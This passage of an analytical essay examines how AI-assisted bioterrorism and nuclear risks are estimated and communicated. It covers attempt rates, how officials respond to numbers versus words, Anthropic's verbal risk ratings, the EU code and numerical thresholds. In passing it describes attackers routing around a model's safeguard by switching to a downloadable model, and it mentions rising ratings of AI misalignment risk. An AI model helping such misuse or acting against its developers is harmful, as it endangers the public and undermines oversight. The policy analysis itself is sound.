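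Bunn's figure covers a decade and Mueller's a single attempt, so they aren't directly comparable. Bunn assumed two capable groups, each with a 30% chance of trying in any year, or about six attempts in ten years. His 29% figure implies that each attempt has about a 5.6% chance of success. At Mueller's more generous rate, the chance that at least one of six attempts succeeds would be about one in 175,000. Most of the gap therefore comes from the chance that an attempt succeeds, which differs by a factor of nearly 60,000, while the number of attempts accounts for a factor of six.

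That chance depends heavily on how determined the attackers are. Mueller's calculation allows one try at each barrier, as if the barrier were a component that either works or fails. If a group could instead make three independent tries at each barrier, with the same 50% chance each time, it would get past a given barrier 87.5% of the time and past all twenty about 7% of the time, which is slightly higher than Bunn assumed.

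Neither assumption is right for every barrier. A group that fails to machine a part can try again, but one that approaches the wrong guard may be arrested before it can. The calculations would be easier to compare if each specified which failures end an attempt and which only delay it. The historical record can't settle the question. *Hardly Existential* (2010) compares deaths from terrorism with deaths from other hazards, but none of those terrorism deaths were caused by a nuclear bomb.

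Even if one accepts Bunn's view of the steps, his estimate depends heavily on the number of attempts. If a group makes one attempt in ten years rather than six attempts, his 29% falls to about 6%. If no capable group wants a nuclear weapon, it falls to zero.

### Who would try with AI

A laboratory trial can measure success at a technical step but not how many people would try to start an epidemic, because its organisers decide who takes part. Participants also work on the task they are given, whereas an attacker who gets stuck can look for an easier one.

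AI may also change how well attackers choose between plans. In Brown and Cox's example, an attacker who can check plan B in advance raises the chance of success from 60% to 72% without carrying out either plan any better. An AI system that could reliably tell people which of their ideas wouldn't work would have a similar effect, and a laboratory trial that assigned everyone the same method wouldn't detect this effect. Such a system might also discourage people whose ideas were all hopeless.

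Attackers can switch between AI models too. Suppose ten people a year attempt some attack, and each has a 10% chance of success with the best model, 6% with a freely downloadable one and 1% with no AI. If everyone uses the best model, one attack a year succeeds on average. The company behind that model then adds a safeguard that blocks all such help. If the ten people carry on without AI, successes fall by 90%, but if they download the other model, successes fall by only 40%. A company that tests its safeguard only on its own model could report a 90% reduction in risk when attackers would switch and the actual reduction would be 40%.

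How fast attackers adapt probably varies with the crime. Ransomware gangs attack repeatedly and soon learn which victims pay. Someone planning a single epidemic gets little feedback and may know almost nothing about the defences, so treating that person's choices as fixed may be less of a mistake. But even a lone attacker may hear that a new model is good at biology, or that the police caught someone who used it. The number of people who try could rise or fall with a model's reputation, whether or not it is accurate.

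Righetti allows for this by assuming that AI doubles the rate of attempts among people without a relevant doctorate. The table changes that assumption and keeps his other central values.

| Attempts by people without a doctorate, once AI helps | Annual epidemic risk with AI | Increase over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Half as common | 0.5% | 3-fold |
| Unchanged | 0.8% | 5-fold |
| Twice as common (Righetti's assumption) | 1.4% | 8-fold |
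| Ten times as common | 5.9% | 34-fold |

Every row assumes the same success rates in the laboratory, so even a perfect trial couldn't show which row is right. Comparing the risk with and without AI doesn't remove the problem, because here AI changes the number of attempts. Instead of a single figure, analysts could publish a table like this one, with separate attempt rates for models that are restricted, widely available or free to download. They would still have to guess the rates, but readers could see how the risk depends on decisions that AI companies and governments have yet to make.

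## What decision-makers do with numbers and with words

A table of attempt rates would help officials only if they used it sensibly, and many critics of quantification doubt that they do. These critics worry more that a minister will assume somebody measured the 0.15% than that the number is wrong. Researchers don't have to wait for an epidemic to test whether readers make this assumption.

### Officials who receive percentages

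American intelligence agencies have often sided with critics of numerical estimates. In a 2007 estimate on Iraq, they explained that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". In 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts not to express likelihood as percentages.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, turned this worry into predictions. If numbers look more solid than they are, officials who receive them might approve risky actions more readily, react more strongly in whichever direction the estimate points, or see less need to gather information before deciding. The researchers registered their predictions in advance and ran survey experiments that compared responses to numerical and verbal estimates among 407 national security professionals and 3,017 people recruited online.

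Participants who received numbers were less willing to support the proposed actions and more interested in gathering information. The critics had expected the opposite on both points.

One plausible explanation is that vague words let readers supply a number they like. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues, the officer who wrote this expected readers to take it to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable. The 70% chance of failure is harder to overlook when the estimate is written as "30%".

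Words also make it easy to compare options without saying how good any of them is. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal told President Obama that sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan offered "the best prospect for success", which could still have been a poor one. Similarly, an AI company that says a safeguard "substantially reduces" a risk hasn't said how much risk remains.

The experiments don't show that numbers lead to better decisions. If numbers make people more hesitant about any proposed action, they could delay a useful AI safeguard as easily as a reckless model release. Hostage rescues and drone strikes, two of the decisions that Friedman and colleagues discuss, also tend to have chances of success well above one in a thousand. And real officials do sometimes oversell a number, as they did with the reactor study's executive summary in 1975.

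The same research did find, however, that answering in numbers made participants more overconfident when they judged probabilities themselves, especially if their judgement was already poor. False precision may therefore begin with the expert who writes "0.15%", before any minister sees it.

That is awkward for surveys of biologists and security specialists, many of whom rarely put probabilities on anything. Training might help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports a study of 1,894 national security officials in which two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements of uncertainty. But trainers need questions with known answers to show people their mistakes, and few such questions exist about events as rare as an engineered epidemic.

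### Numbers beside stories

Officials who don't get a number will often get a story instead, and stories are well documented to distort judgements of probability. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations.

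An invasion and a suspension of relations together can't be more likely than a suspension of relations, because every case of both is also a case of the suspension. Yet the analysts' average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% for the two together and 0.14% for the suspension alone. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983).

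These analysts answered in percentages, so a persuasive story can distort an estimate even when it is given as a number. An expert asked for the probability of the enterovirus attack in the Munich exercise could easily give a higher figure than a colleague asked about engineered pandemics in general. Organisers can catch this error by asking each expert about the general event first, then the specific one.

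Tversky and Kahneman also found that people made the mistake less often when they could picture cases. In a question about a health survey, 65% of respondents thought that men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack were more common than men who had had a heart attack. Among respondents asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made the mistake. People have no such group to picture when they consider an epidemic that has never happened.

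Many briefings combine a narrative with a number, as Touzet and colleagues recommend for AI. Nathan Dieckmann, Paul Slovic and Ellen Peters tested this combination in *The Use of Narrative Evidence and Explicit Likelihood by Decisionmakers Varying in Numeracy* (2009). In two studies, they gave members of the public forecasts with a stated likelihood, some with narrative evidence as well. People at every level of numerical skill could use the stated likelihood when there was no narrative, but when there was one, the less numerate relied more on the narrative and the more numerate relied more on the stated likelihood.

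Two ministers could therefore read the same briefing and form different ideas of the risk. Some readers may ignore the "0.15% a year" attached to a frightening scenario. A second scenario in which the attacker fails might help less numerate readers more than the figure does, although this experiment didn't test that.

Officials sometimes leave out the range around an estimate because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether it does in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020). They ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, using facts such as unemployment figures. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Verbal statements of uncertainty caused most of that drop, while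 numerical ranges had little effect.

So there is little reason to publish a figure without a range just to seem trustworthy. But a government's unemployment figure might be wrong by a few per cent, while the top of Righetti's baseline range is seventy times the bottom. Readers who accept an error of a few per cent may take a seventyfold range to mean that nobody knows anything.

These experiments partly support the critics. People do produce overconfident numbers, but the readers in these studies didn't treat numbers as justification for acting. Stories are no safer, because they can raise probability estimates and draw attention away from any number beside them. None of the studies used a harm as rare and unfamiliar as an AI-assisted epidemic, so how officials would react to one is still partly a guess.

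### "Very low but not negligible"

AI companies mostly rate such risks in words. On the web page for its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) says its Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". But the first one, Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), gives every overall rating in words. Anthropic rated its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and from novel kinds as "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

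In a footnote, Anthropic cites Righetti's report as the source for the statement that AI "could materially increase the likelihood" of such attacks. Righetti had estimated a sevenfold increase under stated conditions, whereas "materially" could mean a 20% increase or a hundredfold one. The vaguer word avoids presenting a conditional estimate as a forecast, but Anthropic could have given both the estimate and its conditions in one more sentence.

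The phrase "very low but not negligible" could describe an annual risk of one in a million or one in a thousand. Anthropic also applies it both to the risk that its models add to the risk from other developers and to the total risk if every developer had similar models and practices. If ten developers each added the same amount, the second risk would be ten times the first, so the phrase would have to cover at least a tenfold range.

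It is also unclear how the ratings combine likelihood with severity. Anthropic considers novel weapons much harder to make than known ones, and calls the sequence of events that would lead to their use "highly unlikely". Yet it rates the risk from novel weapons "low" and the risk from known ones "very low". This makes sense if the ratings account for the greater damage a novel weapon could do, or for Anthropic's greater uncertainty, but readers can't tell how much each contributed.

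In August, Anthropic revised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February, after finding that some of its safeguards against biological misuse hadn't covered part of its traffic. It now rates that risk as "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, summarises the August rating for biological risk as "low, but not negligible".

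Readers can't tell from the words alone how much higher a "low" risk is than a "very low" one. If "low" means one in 1,000 and "very low" means one in 100,000, the risk was a hundred times higher than Anthropic had thought. If the estimate only just crossed the boundary between the two, the difference could be a few per cent.

In the same report, Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. The increase might not reflect a higher best estimate. Anthropic added that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating, and The Next Web attributes the increase to uncertainty. If Anthropic had used a number and a range, it could have shown greater uncertainty by widening only the range, but with a single phrase it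 could only raise the rating.

Readers of the ratings face the same problem Kent found among his colleagues. thezvi is inclined to call the misalignment risk "medium", and says that "very low", "low" and "medium" seem to have no strict definitions.

Verbal probabilities are also hard to combine. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its claim that one kind of hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" with four narrower claims, two of them "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". "Very unlikely" may be justified if the four rest on separate evidence, but it may be too strong if they rest largely on the same tests. With numbers, readers could see how independent Anthropic had assumed the evidence to be, though not whether that assumption was right.

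Outsiders can still examine the argument behind a phrase. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its February rating of "very low" for the risk from automated research, a different subject from misuse. METR had access to some unpublished material that most readers can't see. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the policy behind these reports, the research organisation GovAI welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

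### Severe harm and the European code

OpenAI's safety policy quantifies the size of a harm but not its probability. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a harm counts as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Righetti's threshold of $100 billion is the lowest plausible reading of the economic criterion.

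Righetti also used the figure differently, comparing $100 billion with an average loss per year, whereas OpenAI's definition describes how bad an event would be if it happened. Suppose an attack would cost $1 trillion and has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year. It would easily count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition, but the expected loss is only $1 billion a year, a hundredth of Righetti's threshold.

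OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but doesn't define how low the probability of that harm must be. The dollar figure helps OpenAI decide which dangers to track, but the company must still judge whether a tracked danger has become acceptable, much as Anthropic does.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models who sign its safety chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, including risks from biological weapons and cyberattacks, but these estimates don't have to be numerical.

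The text allows these estimates to be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. Its examples include a single score such as "moderate", a grid that pairs an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact, and a grid with ranges of percentages and of damage in euros. A company can therefore meet the format requirement using only words. Rating probability and impact separately would still improve on "low risk", because readers could see whether the company expected a rare catastrophe or a more frequent, smaller harm.

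Signatories must also define tiers of risk by what a model can do, and explain how they use these tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. They may add estimates of risk, so the code leaves open whether a probability should ever determine if a company can release a model.

### A numerical limit on risk

SaferAI, the organisation behind the cyberattack models, wants numerical limits on AI risk like those in aviation. Aviation regulators expect the designers of large airliners to show that any failure that would destroy the aircraft has less than about a one-in-a-billion chance of happening per flight hour.

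Regulators based the one-in-a-billion figure on experience. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators took that rate as the total allowance, assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible failures of this kind, and divided the allowance among them, which gives one per billion flight hours for each.

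AI regulators have no comparable record of catastrophes to start from, so they would have to decide directly how much risk the public should accept. That may be reasonable, but checking compliance would be much harder than in aviation. If an airliner's systems were a hundred times more dangerous than the overall allowance, they would cause a crash every 100,000 flight hours, or about 15 a year in a fleet of 500 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. But an AI company's estimate of epidemic risk could be a hundred times too low for decades before anyone had proof.

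In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommended that companies set a risk threshold, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They thought risk thresholds were more principled, because risk is what people ultimately care about, but harder to evaluate reliably. If risk estimates became more reliable, risk thresholds could play a more direct part in decisions.

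Suppose a regulator decides that AI may add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic. In Righetti's model, with the central values from his main table, each extra percentage point in science and engineering graduates' success rate adds about 0.04 points to that chance. The limit would therefore allow their success rate to rise by 2.5 points, from 1% to 3.5%, if AI helped nobody else and didn't change how many people tried.

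But with the attempt rate from his appendix, which is thirty times lower, the same limit would allow a rise of about 76 points. Even the stricter limit of 2.5 points would be hard to enforce. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices was far too small to show whether the models had exceeded it.

Opponents of numerical limits fear that a developer will take inputs that are little more than guesses and adjust them until the total falls below the limit. The calculation would then give a scientific appearance to a decision the developer had already made.

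Anthropic's August figures for novel weapons can be used to test this, though nobody has suggested that Anthropic adjusted them for such a purpose. thezvi reports a 1–10% chance that each well-resourced group tries to develop such a weapon, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone uses the resulting weapon or releases it by accident. The overall range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches those inputs if there are about ten such groups.

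Suppose a regulator sets the limit at 1 in 10,000 per decade. The two middle columns below use invented values within the reported ranges, and every column assumes ten groups.

| Input | Lowest values | Adjusted values | Middle values | Highest values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A group makes an attempt | 1% | 1.4% | 3% | 10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1% | 1.4% | 3% | 10% |
| Use or accidental release in a decade | 5% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
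| Total risk per decade | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,200 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 50 |

A developer that started with the middle values would be about nine times over the limit. It could get below the limit by roughly halving each input while keeping every value inside the published range. A reviewer who objected to 1.4% would have little evidence that 3% was better, so the worry is justified in this example.

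Anthropic expects such a weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19, according to thezvi. One estimate in Anthropic's February report puts the pandemic's cost to the United States alone at about $16 trillion. If the weapon did ten times that damage, the expected loss would be about $800 million a year at the lowest probability and $320 billion a year at the highest. Anthropic calls the whole sequence "highly unlikely", which could describe either probability.

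Giving up numbers wouldn't prevent this kind of adjustment, because a company can reword a threshold at least as easily as it can halve a probability. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" attackers. According to The Next Web, it now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, and the August report concludes that Anthropic's models may provide significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. Anthropic says the revision better matches the threat it is concerned about, which may be true.

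Critics can also dispute numbers more specifically than words. In February, Anthropic described this sequence only in words, as several plausible steps that were highly unlikely to happen together. After it published figures, thezvi could object that 5–20% seemed far too low for the chance of use or accidental release, given the historical record. If the true figure were 50%, even the lowest total would rise tenfold, to 1 in 2,000, well above the limit in the example.

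A regulator could make the inputs harder for developers to adjust by setting the least certain ones itself, such as how many groups would attempt misuse, and requiring every developer to use them. Each developer would then supply only what it can measure, such as how much its model helps people in a laboratory. The regulator's guesses might be just as wrong, but no company could choose them to suit its own model.

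Requiring the top of the range to fall below the limit would be stricter but could rule out almost everything. The top of Righetti's range is 1.4% a year *without* significant AI help, so a developer whose model added no risk would still fail a 0.1% limit on total risk. A limit on the increase caused by AI avoids that problem, but someone would still have to estimate how many more people would try.
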